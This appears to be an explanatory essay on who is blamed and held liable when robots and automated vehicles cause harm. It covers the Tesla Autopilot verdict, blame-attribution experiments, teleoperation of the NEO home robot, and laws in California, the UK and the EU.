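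### A jury looks beyond the driver

A civil case in Florida ended differently. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he was supposed to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026) and hit a parked Chevrolet. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

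In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the victims' side. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, the plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to make sure they paid attention. They also said the name "Autopilot" misled people. In a 2016 video that later turned out to be staged, Tesla had told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

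Only about $43 million of the roughly $243 million award against Tesla reflects its share of the blame. The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third. The other $200 million is punitive damages, which punish a company for its conduct and do not depend on how the jury divided the fault. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

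Tesla says the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot. In a statement that WYSU (2025) published before the trial, the company said McGee was speeding and overriding Autopilot by pressing the accelerator while he searched for his phone. After the verdict, Tesla again argued that the car was not defective and that McGee alone caused the injuries.

Business groups support the company on appeal in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The plaintiffs said the car should have had three more features: a block on using Autopilot in unsuitable places, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The brief argues that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. It also says the third feature could make a car stop for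 imaginary hazards and cause a collision behind it.

The point about the accelerator is a good answer to the complaint about braking, since a driver pressing the pedal seems to be telling the car to go, but it is a weaker answer to the other two complaints. If Autopilot had refused to work on that road, or had warned McGee earlier to pay attention, he might never have felt free to look for the phone. But people also reach for dropped phones in ordinary cars. How much blame Tesla deserves therefore depends on whether McGee would have kept his eyes on the road without Autopilot, which no data from the car could show.

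In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the losses. The second option would reduce the total to about $170 million. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, with its latest entry in July.

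McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone because he had a great deal of control over the car, and the jury faulted Tesla as well as him. As with the Therac-25 accidents, the verdict came long after the event, when lawyers had spent years gathering evidence about the machine. Some of that evidence was hard to get, and Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had said did not exist.

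In two other drivers' cases, both tried in 2023, juries found for Tesla over crashes that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot. After one of the trials, jurors told Reuters that Tesla had warned drivers about the system and that the driver's distraction was to blame. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, quoted by Carrier Management, said juries were still focused on "a human in the driver's seat being where the buck stops". The second verdict is weaker evidence that juries hold the driver responsible, because the jury had to decide only whether the car had a manufacturing defect, and Tesla disputed whether Autopilot was on.

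Tesla had to pay for its third of the fault in the Key Largo crash because the victims were bystanders. Marquette Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that under most states' rules a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would collect nothing from the company.

### How people divide blame

Psychologists have studied blame by asking many people to judge the same failure with one detail changed, such as how autonomous the robot is. For *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds observed a delivery robot in a hospital, then ran a laboratory experiment with four conditions, varying the robot's autonomy and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, people gave it more credit and more blame, and gave less to themselves and the other participants. When the robot explained its behaviour, people blamed the other participants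 less, but they did not blame the robot less.

*Attributing Blame to Robots*, by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan, found a similar pattern with written scenarios about teams of people and robots whose tasks went wrong. Participants divided the blame between the human, the robot and the surroundings. They blamed a robot without autonomy only slightly more than the surroundings. When they read that the robot was autonomous, they blamed it almost as much as the human, who still received the most blame.

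More autonomous robots may not protect their operators from blame, although these results seem to suggest that they will. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described cars with two drivers, one in control and the other able to intervene, and varied whether each driver was a person or a machine. In every story the car killed a pedestrian. In some, the first driver was doing the right thing until the second wrongly took over. Participants blamed the second driver more, whether it was human or machine. In others, the first driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it. When a person and a machine both failed in this way, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

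Tempe was such a case because the software misclassified Herzberg and Vasquez did not correct it. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient on faulty automation, and suggest that governments set safety standards in advance. The Key Largo jury also blamed the human more, but it was hardly lenient on Tesla, which it held 33 per cent responsible and ordered to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

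*Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) seems to point the other way. It found that people blamed an automated system and its creators more for causing a crash than they blamed a human for causing a similar one. Part of the conflict comes from the different cases the studies compared. Liu and Du asked about crashes that one side had caused, while in Awad and colleagues' study the machine received relatively little blame when both sides had failed.

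The studies of autonomy also measure something different from the studies of shared driving. Suppose people give an operator 80 per cent of the blame and a simple robot 20, but give them 60 and 40 when the robot is autonomous. It would be correct to report either that autonomy doubled the robot's share or that the operator still gets most of the blame.

A participant who blames "the car" may mean the company that made it. If researchers don't offer the company as a possible answer, they cannot tell whether participants who choose "the car" are excusing the company or blaming it.

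### Blaming drivers who couldn't have coped

*Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people blame drivers simply because they don't realise how hard it is to take over from a machine. Participants read about crashes of partly automated cars, judged how able the driver was to avoid them, and divided responsibility between the driver, the vehicle and its manufacturer. They blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

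Beckers and colleagues recommend making the public more aware of how automation affects drivers. That may help, but their result suggests it won't be enough, because participants already partly understood the problem and still mainly blamed the driver. Perhaps they thought the driver had accepted responsibility by switching the system on. If so, they disagree with Beckers and colleagues about how much responsibility a driver can fairly accept, and more facts about reaction times may not persuade them.

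In *The Existence of Manual Mode Increases Human Blame for AI Mistakes* (2024), Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues compared machines that a person could in theory take over with machines that had no manual mode. People blamed the human more when a manual mode existed, even if the human had no time to use it or could not have used it properly. Having a manual mode seems to make it easier to imagine the human preventing the harm, and to see the human as one of its causes. In another of their experiments, participants preferred to have a manual mode even when it cost more and the automatic mode worked better.

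This is the closest experiments have come to producing a moral crumple zone. The button gives the operator no useful control, but the operator gets more blame for having it. A company could add a stop button in good faith and still shift more of the blame onto its supervisors when something goes wrong.

### What a written scenario leaves out

Nearly all of these results come from people judging imaginary events whose facts are given to them. In real cases, people argue about the facts, such as which phone the driver was looking at or whether a company has hidden data. Elish's crumple zones form while the facts are still coming out, as early headlines and a video of the driver's face settle people's opinions, and an experiment that supplies all the facts at once cannot reproduce this.

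Participants also rate blame without deliberating as jurors do, and nobody loses money or freedom because of their ratings. A person who rates a driver's blame at six out of seven might still refuse to convict her of a crime. Averages can hide disagreement too. If half the participants blame only the driver and the other half blame only the manufacturer, the average will look the same as if everyone favoured an even split.

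Some researchers have used real robots, though the harm is much milder. In *When Robots Appear to Have a Mind* (2019), Van der Woerdt and Haselager showed people videos of a small humanoid robot failing at tasks. In some videos the robot seemed unable to do the task, and in others it seemed not to be trying. Viewers saw more agency in the robot when it seemed not to be trying and, to some extent, held it more responsible. A robot's manner can therefore affect how much people blame it, even if its software is equally at fault. These findings may not apply to serious harm, such as a robot breaking a resident's hip.

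### Do operators feel less responsible?

Working beside a robot may also weaken operators' "sense of agency", psychologists' term for the feeling of controlling one's actions and their outcomes. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of Intentional Agency Towards Robots Reduces One's Own Sense of Agency*, had people stop an inflating balloon before it burst, which lost them points. Sometimes they worked alone, and sometimes a small toy robot called Cozmo could stop the balloon too. People felt less control over the outcome when Cozmo took part. A mechanical air pump in Cozmo's place did not have this effect, which suggests that people were responding to the robot as another agent.

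In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (2004), Hinds, Roberts and Jones had people do a sorting and assembly task with a human or a robot partner. People kept more responsibility for the task when the robot looked like a machine than when it looked like a person, especially if the machine-like robot was their subordinate. A hospital that wants its staff to keep checking on a robot might therefore do better to buy one that looks like a machine.

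*Lean Back or Lean In?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) measured performance directly, rather than inferring it from how much control people felt. Participants searched images of circuit boards for faults, either alone or after a robot had checked the boards and marked the faults it found. The robot was reliable but missed five faults. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups examined nearly all of each board and rated their effort as high.

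The people who relied on the robot seem to have looked without concentrating, and apparently didn't notice they were doing so. That makes their lapse easier to forgive than Vasquez's. She almost certainly knew she was looking at a phone, whereas an inspector may sincerely believe she is doing her best. The employer can more easily find out whether the inspector is concentrating, by secretly adding known faults to the work and counting how many she catches.

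Feeling less in control doesn't reduce what an operator could actually do, so it doesn't by itself excuse her. Operators who feel guilty also don't necessarily deserve to. Amir might lie awake for weeks over Ruth's fall, even though he couldn't have stopped it.

### Blamed and blameworthy

None of these experiments can show who deserves blame. If nine people in ten blame the driver, a carmaker can predict how a jury might react, but all nine may be mistaken. Even the claim that drivers get *too much* blame depends on a moral judgement about what it is fair to expect of them. Beckers and colleagues make that judgement openly, and it is reasonable, but it comes from thinking about control and knowledge and could not have come from a survey.

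People can also get less blame than they deserve. A manager whose decisions made a death likely may get no blame, because nobody outside the company knows her name. Pointing out that the operator is a crumple zone helps correct this only if people also ask who made those decisions, since if they just excuse the operator, nobody is blamed.

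## How does a robot's autonomy, real or claimed, affect the people around it?

Most people who live or work with a robot will never have an accident with it, but it can still change how much control they have over their own lives. Its maker can also wrong them by exaggerating how much it does on its own. This exaggeration affects the remote workers who help operate the robot too, since customers who don't know about these workers won't ask how the company treats them.

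### A robot that brings the tablets

Formosa (2021) argues in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* that a robot's autonomy can increase its user's, although people often assume that one comes at the expense of the other. The paper gives the example of Sally, an elderly woman who cannot move around by herself and would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel. If she has to steer a robot to the kitchen by remote control, she controls more of what it does but has to put down her book. If the robot finds its own way, she can have her tea and keep reading, so its greater operational autonomy gives her more say in how she spends her afternoon.

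The same reasoning applies to medicine. Suppose Tom, who is 71 and has Parkinson's disease, needs tablets at five set times a day, and a late dose can leave him too stiff to walk. He used to spend much of the day watching the clock. Now a robot brings him the right tablets at the right time, and he can work in his shed until it arrives.

In Formosa's terms, Tom can pursue more valuable ends. If the robot encourages him and lets him open the packet himself, it might also strengthen the abilities and attitudes that self-government requires, such as trust in himself. It could also make his choices more authentic. Tom wants to take his medicine, so a reminder helps him act on a desire he endorses. If he refuses a dose in a temper, the robot could ask him why and tell him what is likely to happen if he skips it.

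A badly designed robot could harm Tom in each of these ways. It might turn down a friend's lunch invitation because it clashed with a dose, taking over a choice that matters to him. After a year, he might no longer know what each tablet is for. If the robot looked hurt whenever he refused, he might swallow a tablet just to please it. Formosa adds two dangers. Tom would depend on a company whose faulty software update could stop the robot working, and the company might use what it knew about his low moods to sell him an upgrade.

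Formosa distinguishes three ways to design a robot's decisions. With an "opt in" design, the robot acts only if the user asks. With an "opt out" design, it acts unless the user stops it, and with a "no way out" design, the user has no say. Tom's robot could use all three. It could remind him because he asked it to, tell his nurse about a missed dose unless he cancels the message within ten minutes, and send his records to the manufacturer whether or not he agrees. Messaging the nurse is easy to defend, because a missed dose could harm Tom and he can still cancel the message. Giving him no way to keep his records from the manufacturer is much harder to justify.

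According to Formosa, people who hand an important decision to a robot lose some autonomy even if they opted in. This is right if Tom lets the robot adjust his medication doses and loses the ability to judge them himself. It seems too strong if he can easily change his mind. Tom might ask the robot to keep pestering him on bad days because he knows he stops caring about his health when he is depressed. As long as he can cancel the arrangement on a good day, he is governing himself, much like someone who gives a friend her car keys before a party.

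Nobody yet knows how often robots provide such benefits. Formosa cites a review of social robots for older adults that found few high-quality studies but some signs of reduced agitation, anxiety and loneliness.

### Agreeing to a machine and getting a stranger

Suppose Tom's wife moves the tablets and the robot can't find them, so a worker in another city takes over and looks round the bedroom through its cameras. If Tom believed the robot worked alone, he hasn't consented to a stranger seeing into his bedroom, because his consent covered only what he understood. He might have undressed in front of the robot, or complained to it about his wife.

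The same false belief can lead people to rely on the robot too much. Tom's wife might go away for the weekend because she thinks the robot can deal with mislaid tablets. But if the remote workers finish at six, nobody will find a mislaid evening dose.

Telling Tom about the workers would end the deception, but it is difficult to tell him everything in a way he can understand. Formosa describes a "transparency paradox", in which a privacy policy short enough to understand leaves out much of what happens to the data, while few people can understand a complete one. Disclosure would let Tom refuse, but if he accepted, knowing about the workers could still make him less free at home, since people who feel watched tend to censor themselves.

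### What NEO was said to do

These problems are now practical ones. On 28 October 2025, 1X, a robotics company that began in Norway and now manufactures in California, started taking orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month. It weighs 30 kg, wears a knitted suit and runs for about four hours on a charge.

The launch announcement *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) said that owners could give NEO a list of chores, choose a time and come back to a cleaner home. Its examples were folding laundry, organising shelves and tidying up. Further down, it listed more modest tasks that NEO would do from the first day, including opening the door to guests, fetching things and turning off lights. For a chore NEO didn't know, the owner could book a "1X Expert" to guide it.

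A careful reader could work out that a person might be folding the laundry, but the launch video made this easier to miss. The Express Tribune's *£15k humanoid robot cleaner Neo sparks privacy fears with 'expert mode' feature* quotes the video's presenter as telling owners to focus on what matters "while Neo does the rest".

Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO before the launch. It fetched water from the fridge, put forks in a dishwasher and folded her sweater, but did none of this autonomously (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). A 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset was controlling its body and looking through its cameras.

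Bernt Børnich, the company's founder and chief executive, made predictions that are hard to reconcile. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* quotes him as saying that NEO would do "most of the things in your home autonomously" when it shipped, though the quality would vary. The Jerusalem Post reports that he admitted human operators would do most of the work at first. These predictions could both be true if NEO did many small jobs, such as switching off lights, while operators did the long ones. But a buyer who mainly wanted help with laundry could not tell from these statements how often a stranger would be doing it.

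### Who can see into the house?

1X has promised owners a good deal of control over these sessions. An operator connects only with the owner's permission and at an agreed time, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра. Owners can declare rooms off limits and have the software blur people in the picture, and a ring on NEO's head lights up during a session. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company as saying that it does not sell the data or use it to profile owners, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO.

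Early buyers must still accept that employees can see into their homes and control the robot there, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. Børnich told the *Journal* that anyone buying NEO in 2026 was "okay with that social contract", because the company could not improve the product without customers' data. He also acknowledged that a security breach was always possible.

In Formosa's terms, the sessions are opt-in, which protects the buyer. If she has booked an operator for ten on Tuesday, she can put her bank statements away and go out. But if she refuses all sessions, she may have paid $20,000 for a robot that only opens doors and fetches things.

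The buyer is also consenting on behalf of her children, guests and cleaner, who never agreed to the arrangement, so full disclosure to her does not settle whether it is fair to them. A glowing ring will mean little to a visitor unless somebody explains it. Blurring helps to protect these people, but it could make it harder for an operator to tell which way a child is about to run.

Nobody has yet reported how these privacy controls work for customers. 1X took 10,000 orders within five days of the launch. In *NEO Factory* (2026), published in April, 1X wrote that the first robots off its production line were going to its own staff to test at home, and that customers would start receiving theirs in 2026. On 3 November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described NEO as "upcoming". By then some employees were using spare NEO heads to run their smart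 homes, and one defective head had found and played a film on request. Компьютерра's headline announcing that humanoids have finally arrived in people's flats was premature. If only employees have lived with the privacy controls, the test is weak, because they may be reluctant to complain about their employer's product.

### The defence of learning in people's homes

Компьютерра calls remote operation the most honest route to a useful home robot. A factory is predictable, but at home a cat may sleep on the keyboard, a sock may fall behind the sofa, or somebody may move the cups to another cupboard. Simulators reproduce this variety poorly, so the robot has to learn in real homes. Each remotely operated session gets a chore done, such as the dishes, and gives the robot an example to learn from. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that 1X has said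 openly that people will do some of the work, and that the company describes this as a short-term plan.

In *first humanoid home robot*, a message to a mailing list, the roboticist Dave Touretzky (2025) accepts that remote operation is an interim strategy, but says the reviewer Marques Brownlee "rightly roasts" 1X for faking it until it makes it.

The charge of secrecy is wrong, because 1X's chief executive discussed the operators with a national newspaper before anyone had bought a NEO. A buyer who understands that she is helping to train a product is in much the same position as someone who pays for early access to unfinished software, except that this product operates inside her home, including her bedroom.

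However, "temporary" is a prediction, and disclosure doesn't ensure that it will prove correct. Fortune (2025) notes that a housekeeper who charges $220 for a weekly visit would cost $20,000 in less than two years, so NEO might be good value. That assumes it can do a housekeeper's work. If an operator did an hour of chores a day and cost 1X $20 an hour, she would cost about $600 a month, more than the $499 monthly subscription. If NEO learned slowly, the company would have to limit her hours, raise the price or hire somebody cheaper.

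The Robot Report suggests that 1X openly sell NEO as a way for people to do housework remotely. A "remote maid" would sound less futuristic, but customers would know what they were buying even if the robot never learned to work alone. The privacy problem would remain, especially for the people who need the robot most. *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, by Abdullahi, reports that 1X eventually hopes to help elderly and disabled people. Someone who can't get out of bed without help can't realistically refuse a remote session, however clearly the company explains it.

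### The name "Full Self-Driving"

A product's name can give a false impression that the small print doesn't correct. For years Tesla sold a package called "Full Self-Driving" that was only Level 2, meaning the driver still had to watch the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused the company of misleading buyers, and in December 2025 a state administrative judge agreed. Tesla argued that it told drivers repeatedly, on its website and in the car, that they had to pay attention. It had also added "(Supervised)" to the name in 2024, which corrected the old name but also contradicted it, because a car that needs a supervisor isn't fully self-driving.

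Some evidence suggests that a driving system's name affects what people think is safe to do while using it. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a survey of about 2,000 drivers, who were told the names of Level 2 systems but not their makers. Asked about "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of four other names. Some drivers had presumably heard of Autopilot already, so they may have been responding to its reputation as well as its name.

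In 2022, a later survey by the institute found that 42 per cent of regular Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 53 per cent of people who used General Motors' Super Cruise, even though that name is much less ambitious. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, and that experience may have influenced them more than a name would.

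An accurate name for the system would help buyers who don't know what it can do. It would be less help to a driver who knows the rules but stops paying attention because the car hasn't made a mistake for weeks. That driver needs a car that checks whether she is watching the road.

### Secret operators in the laboratory

Researchers sometimes run "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which someone secretly controls part or all of a robot while the participants think it is acting alone. The name comes from the man behind the curtain in the story. The players who blamed Robovie for miscounting their objects were in one of these studies. The method lets researchers find out how people would respond to a robot that engineers can't yet build, before anyone spends years developing it.

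In 2012 the roboticist Laurel Riek reviewed 54 experiments in which a hidden person controlled some or all of what the robot did. The operator handled speech in 72 per cent of them. Fewer than 4 per cent of the papers reported measuring the operator's errors, and about 5 per cent reported training the operator. Readers of the other papers can't tell how much the results depended on the operator's skill. Riek proposed that researchers report who the operator was, what they could see and do, and how often they made mistakes.

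Better reporting protects a study's readers, but not the participants it deceives. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no honest method would work. It forbids deceiving people about research that is likely to cause them physical pain or severe distress. Researchers must explain the deception as soon as they can, preferably at the end of the session, and let participants withdraw their data. In 2014 Riek and the philosopher Don Howard proposed a code for human-robot interaction with a more specific rule, that researchers should use hidden operators sparingly and try to avoid leaving people unable to tell whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.

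Telling participants afterwards that a person was helping to control the robot makes up for most of the deception in a harmless counting game. It does much less for someone who confided in a robot because she thought nobody was listening. She can withdraw her data, but the operator will still remember what she said. Some people with dementia may not understand the explanation. Researchers could often avoid the problem by telling people beforehand that a person may be partly controlling the robot, much as doctors tell patients in a drug trial that they may get a placebo. Participants might then behave a little differently, but when the conversations are about private matters, avoiding the deception is more important.

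### The people at the controls

Hidden operators lose the credit for their work. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests, and many guests did not realise how much of the work remote staff were doing. At the DAWN café in Tokyo, by contrast, people with severe disabilities operate the robots that serve customers, and they talk to the customers as themselves. The café shows that remote operation can give people work they could not otherwise do, and that customers need not be disappointed to learn that a person is operating the robot.

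Disclosure most directly improves the credit workers receive, but it doesn't raise their pay. The *San Francisco Chronicle* reported in 2019 that the Colombians who guided Kiwi's delivery robots around Berkeley earned less than $2 an hour, which was above Colombia's minimum wage. Rest of World reported in 2025 that the workers in Manila who look after shelf-stocking robots in Japan earned between $250 and $315 a month, or less than $2 an hour for full-time work. At that rate, an hour of housework a day would cost a company like 1X less than $60 a month instead of $600.

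The employers can say that these jobs pay at least as well as others nearby and that nobody has to take them. That reasonably answers the claim that the jobs make workers worse off, but not the claim that the workers deserve a larger share of what they produce. A shop in Tokyo saves a local worker's wages, and very little of that saving reaches the workers in Manila. Customers who know about these workers can at least ask how the saving is shared.

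Remote work is also easy to monitor, because every command passes through the employer's software. Some records are necessary to investigate accidents and to protect the people in the room with the robot. But employers can use the same records to make their staff work faster, and Waymo already judges its remote agents partly on how quickly they deal with requests. The records can also help employers replace their staff. Rest of World reported that data from the Manila operators was helping to train robots that would need less human help, and 1X plans to use its operators' sessions in the same way. Operators who know this may still be unable to bargain over it, and may get no extra pay for helping to automate their jobs.

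The operator also risks being blamed for accidents. Suppose she is using NEO to clear a table and knocks a pan onto a child's foot. The log will record that she was in control, but it may not record how little she could feel. Road to VR compares working through a headset and two hand controllers to pouring wine with numb hands, and says there is probably a fair amount of delay too. The child's parents, who have never met her, may easily believe she was careless.

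Telling the parents beforehand that a person would be operating NEO would not protect the operator, and might make them quicker to blame her. She would be better protected if 1X recorded the picture she saw and the connection delay as well as her commands, and let her see that record. Retraining her, as Waymo does with agents who make a mistake, would not help if the equipment was at fault.

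## How does the law assign responsibility for robots?

The law determines whether an operator or anyone else must pay for harm or face a penalty, which is a separate question from whether people blame the operator. Much of the law that covers robots is older than robots. Someone who carelessly injures another person owes damages, and if she was doing her job at the time, her employer usually has to pay them. Lawmakers have recently added rules that move a driver's legal duties to a company, require a person to oversee the machine, or make producers pay without proof that they were careless. More than one of these rules can apply to the same accident.

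Suppose the campus delivery vehicle, which never goes faster than 15 mph, now crosses a public road on its rounds. Maya supervises it and three others from an office. One afternoon its software alerts her that it can't identify something ahead. She is helping another vehicle and misses the alert. The first vehicle drives on and hits Leo as he crosses the road, breaking his leg.

### From the driver to the company

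A police officer who sees a driverless taxi turn illegally has no driver to ticket. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV announced rules that let the officer send the manufacturer a "notice of noncompliance" instead. According to the law firm Covington, officers have been able to do this since 1 July 2026.

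The officer leaves the notice with the vehicle's registration papers, and the company has 72 hours to pass it to the department, or 24 if the officer reports a clear danger of injury. The California State Assembly's briefing for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), points out that the notice carries no set penalty. The police don't have to send the department a copy, so the department may have to rely on the company to report itself. A human driver would get a fine and could lose her licence after enough violations.

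The department's power over permits is a more serious threat. The department used to be able only to suspend or revoke a permit, so when robotaxis run by Cruise, a General Motors company, blocked emergency crews in 2023, it had to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet. It can now order a company to run fewer vehicles, or to keep them out of certain places or bad weather. November's freeway ban was such a restriction, and it probably cost Waymo far more than a traffic fine would have.

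California's rules also set standards for remote drivers and remote assistants. The California DMV matched its definitions of the two jobs to SAE International's after companies objected to its draft, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Both kinds of worker must be able to immobilise a vehicle and must have a driving licence. The licence can be foreign, so Waymo can keep using staff in the Philippines. The rules are weaker on tiredness, because they limit the hours of people who drive heavy vehicles remotely but not of those who drive lighter ones, although California limits taxi drivers' hours.

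The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires each self-driving vehicle that the government authorises to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal. The person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence if the car runs a red light while driving itself. She is still responsible for matters other than how the car drives, such as unpaid tolls or being drunk.

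Her immunity can end if the car tells her to take over, which the Act calls a transition demand. The government must set rules to ensure that she can perceive the demand and has enough time to respond, and that the car drives safely in the meantime. The car must also cope safely if she does nothing. If she hasn't taken over when the time runs out, she can be guilty of any offence that follows, unless the car's failure to cope safely caused it. These rules are meant to prevent instant takeover, which Porter and colleagues gave as an example of an unrealistic role.

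When nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it an offence to use a vehicle on the road with neither a driver nor licensed oversight. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone. The offence extends to anyone who "causes or permits" the use, so a manager could go to prison for it.

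The Act also restricts advertising. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) lists eight restricted terms, including "driverless", "autonomous" and "self-driving". From 7 January 2027, companies may not use these terms to market a vehicle to British users unless the government recognises the vehicle as able to drive itself safely and legally. That appears to rule out Tesla's product name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

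Much of the Act has not yet taken effect. The permit scheme for driverless taxi and bus services came into force on 15 May 2026, but CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* expects full implementation, including the system for authorising vehicles, only in the second half of 2027. Until then, nobody can claim the user-in-charge immunity. The UK Government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* asked for evidence on transition demands, operator licensing and insurance, but the government had not published its response by late July.

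### Requiring a person to oversee the machine

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, overrule it and stop it safely, for example with a stop button. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Another article requires organisations using such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

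These requirements are sensible but hard to measure. They apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and for robots Article 14 gives no figure that an inspector could check, such as how many machines one person may watch. Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

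Article 14 doesn't yet apply to robots, and it will never apply directly to many of them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It also removed machinery, which includes factory arms and warehouse robots, from the AI Act's main requirements. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that how well this works will depend on rules the Commission hasn't written yet.

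Surgical robots are medical devices, not machinery. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry body, complains in *AI omnibus* (2026) that medical devices got no such exemption, so the AI Act still applies directly to their makers. Hospitals may still go on buying older designs, because a model lawfully on sale before August 2028 can generally stay on sale without meeting Article 14 as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

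The US military's rule on autonomous weapons is vaguer. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack, though people sometimes read it that way. It allows weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human involvement, but senior officials must review most such weapons before the military develops or fields them. A commander might exercise judgment only by deciding where and when to release the weapon, and against what kind of target.

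The directive is flexible because a sailor who had to approve every shot at a volley of incoming missiles might be too late to save the ship. But if a weapon kills civilians, investigators have to decide how much judgment was appropriate before they can say that anyone exercised too little. The directive requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and obey the law of war, so they answer to the military for misuse. But it is an internal policy and gives injured civilians no right to compensation.

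### Paying without proof of fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

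The directive replaces one from 1985 and makes clear that software counts as a product. Producers are liable for defects that appear after the sale if the defects come from software or updates under their control. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Ruth's care robot, which learned to hurry residents after it arrived at the home, could therefore be defective even if it worked properly on its first day.

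Few injured people could find a flaw in a robot's software alone. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. The court will also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the injured person may only need to show that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

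A company has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can remove this defence in some cases. The company may then have to pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen. The law can compensate the victim in this way even if nobody deserves blame, so compensation doesn't fill the responsibility gap.

### Who answers for Leo's broken leg?

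In California, an officer who saw the vehicle fail to give way could send a notice to the manufacturer, and the department could restrict the vehicle's routes. Leo would still have to sue to get his treatment paid for, though Covington notes that companies must show they can pay damages before they get a permit. Maya's position is less clear. She might count as a remote driver if her job was to watch the road and brake, since SAE International treats watching the road as part of driving, but she looks more like a remote assistant if she only waited for alerts.

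That distinction matters even more in the UK. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle isn't travelling "autonomously" if someone is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately in the driving. If that was Maya's job, the vehicle was not legally self-driving, and she might be treated as its driver. If she only answered alerts, and the scheme was fully in force, a licensed operator would have had general responsibility for dealing with the problem she missed. Either way, she couldn't claim the user-in-charge immunity, because a user-in-charge has to be inside the vehicle.

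Leo's compensation could depend on the same point. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* explains that a 2018 law confirmed insurers' role in compensating people injured by automated vehicles. That law covers a vehicle only while it is driving itself and nobody needs to monitor it. If Maya had to watch the road, Leo would have to show that she or somebody else was careless. It seems arbitrary that his claim should depend on Maya's job description when he has never met her.

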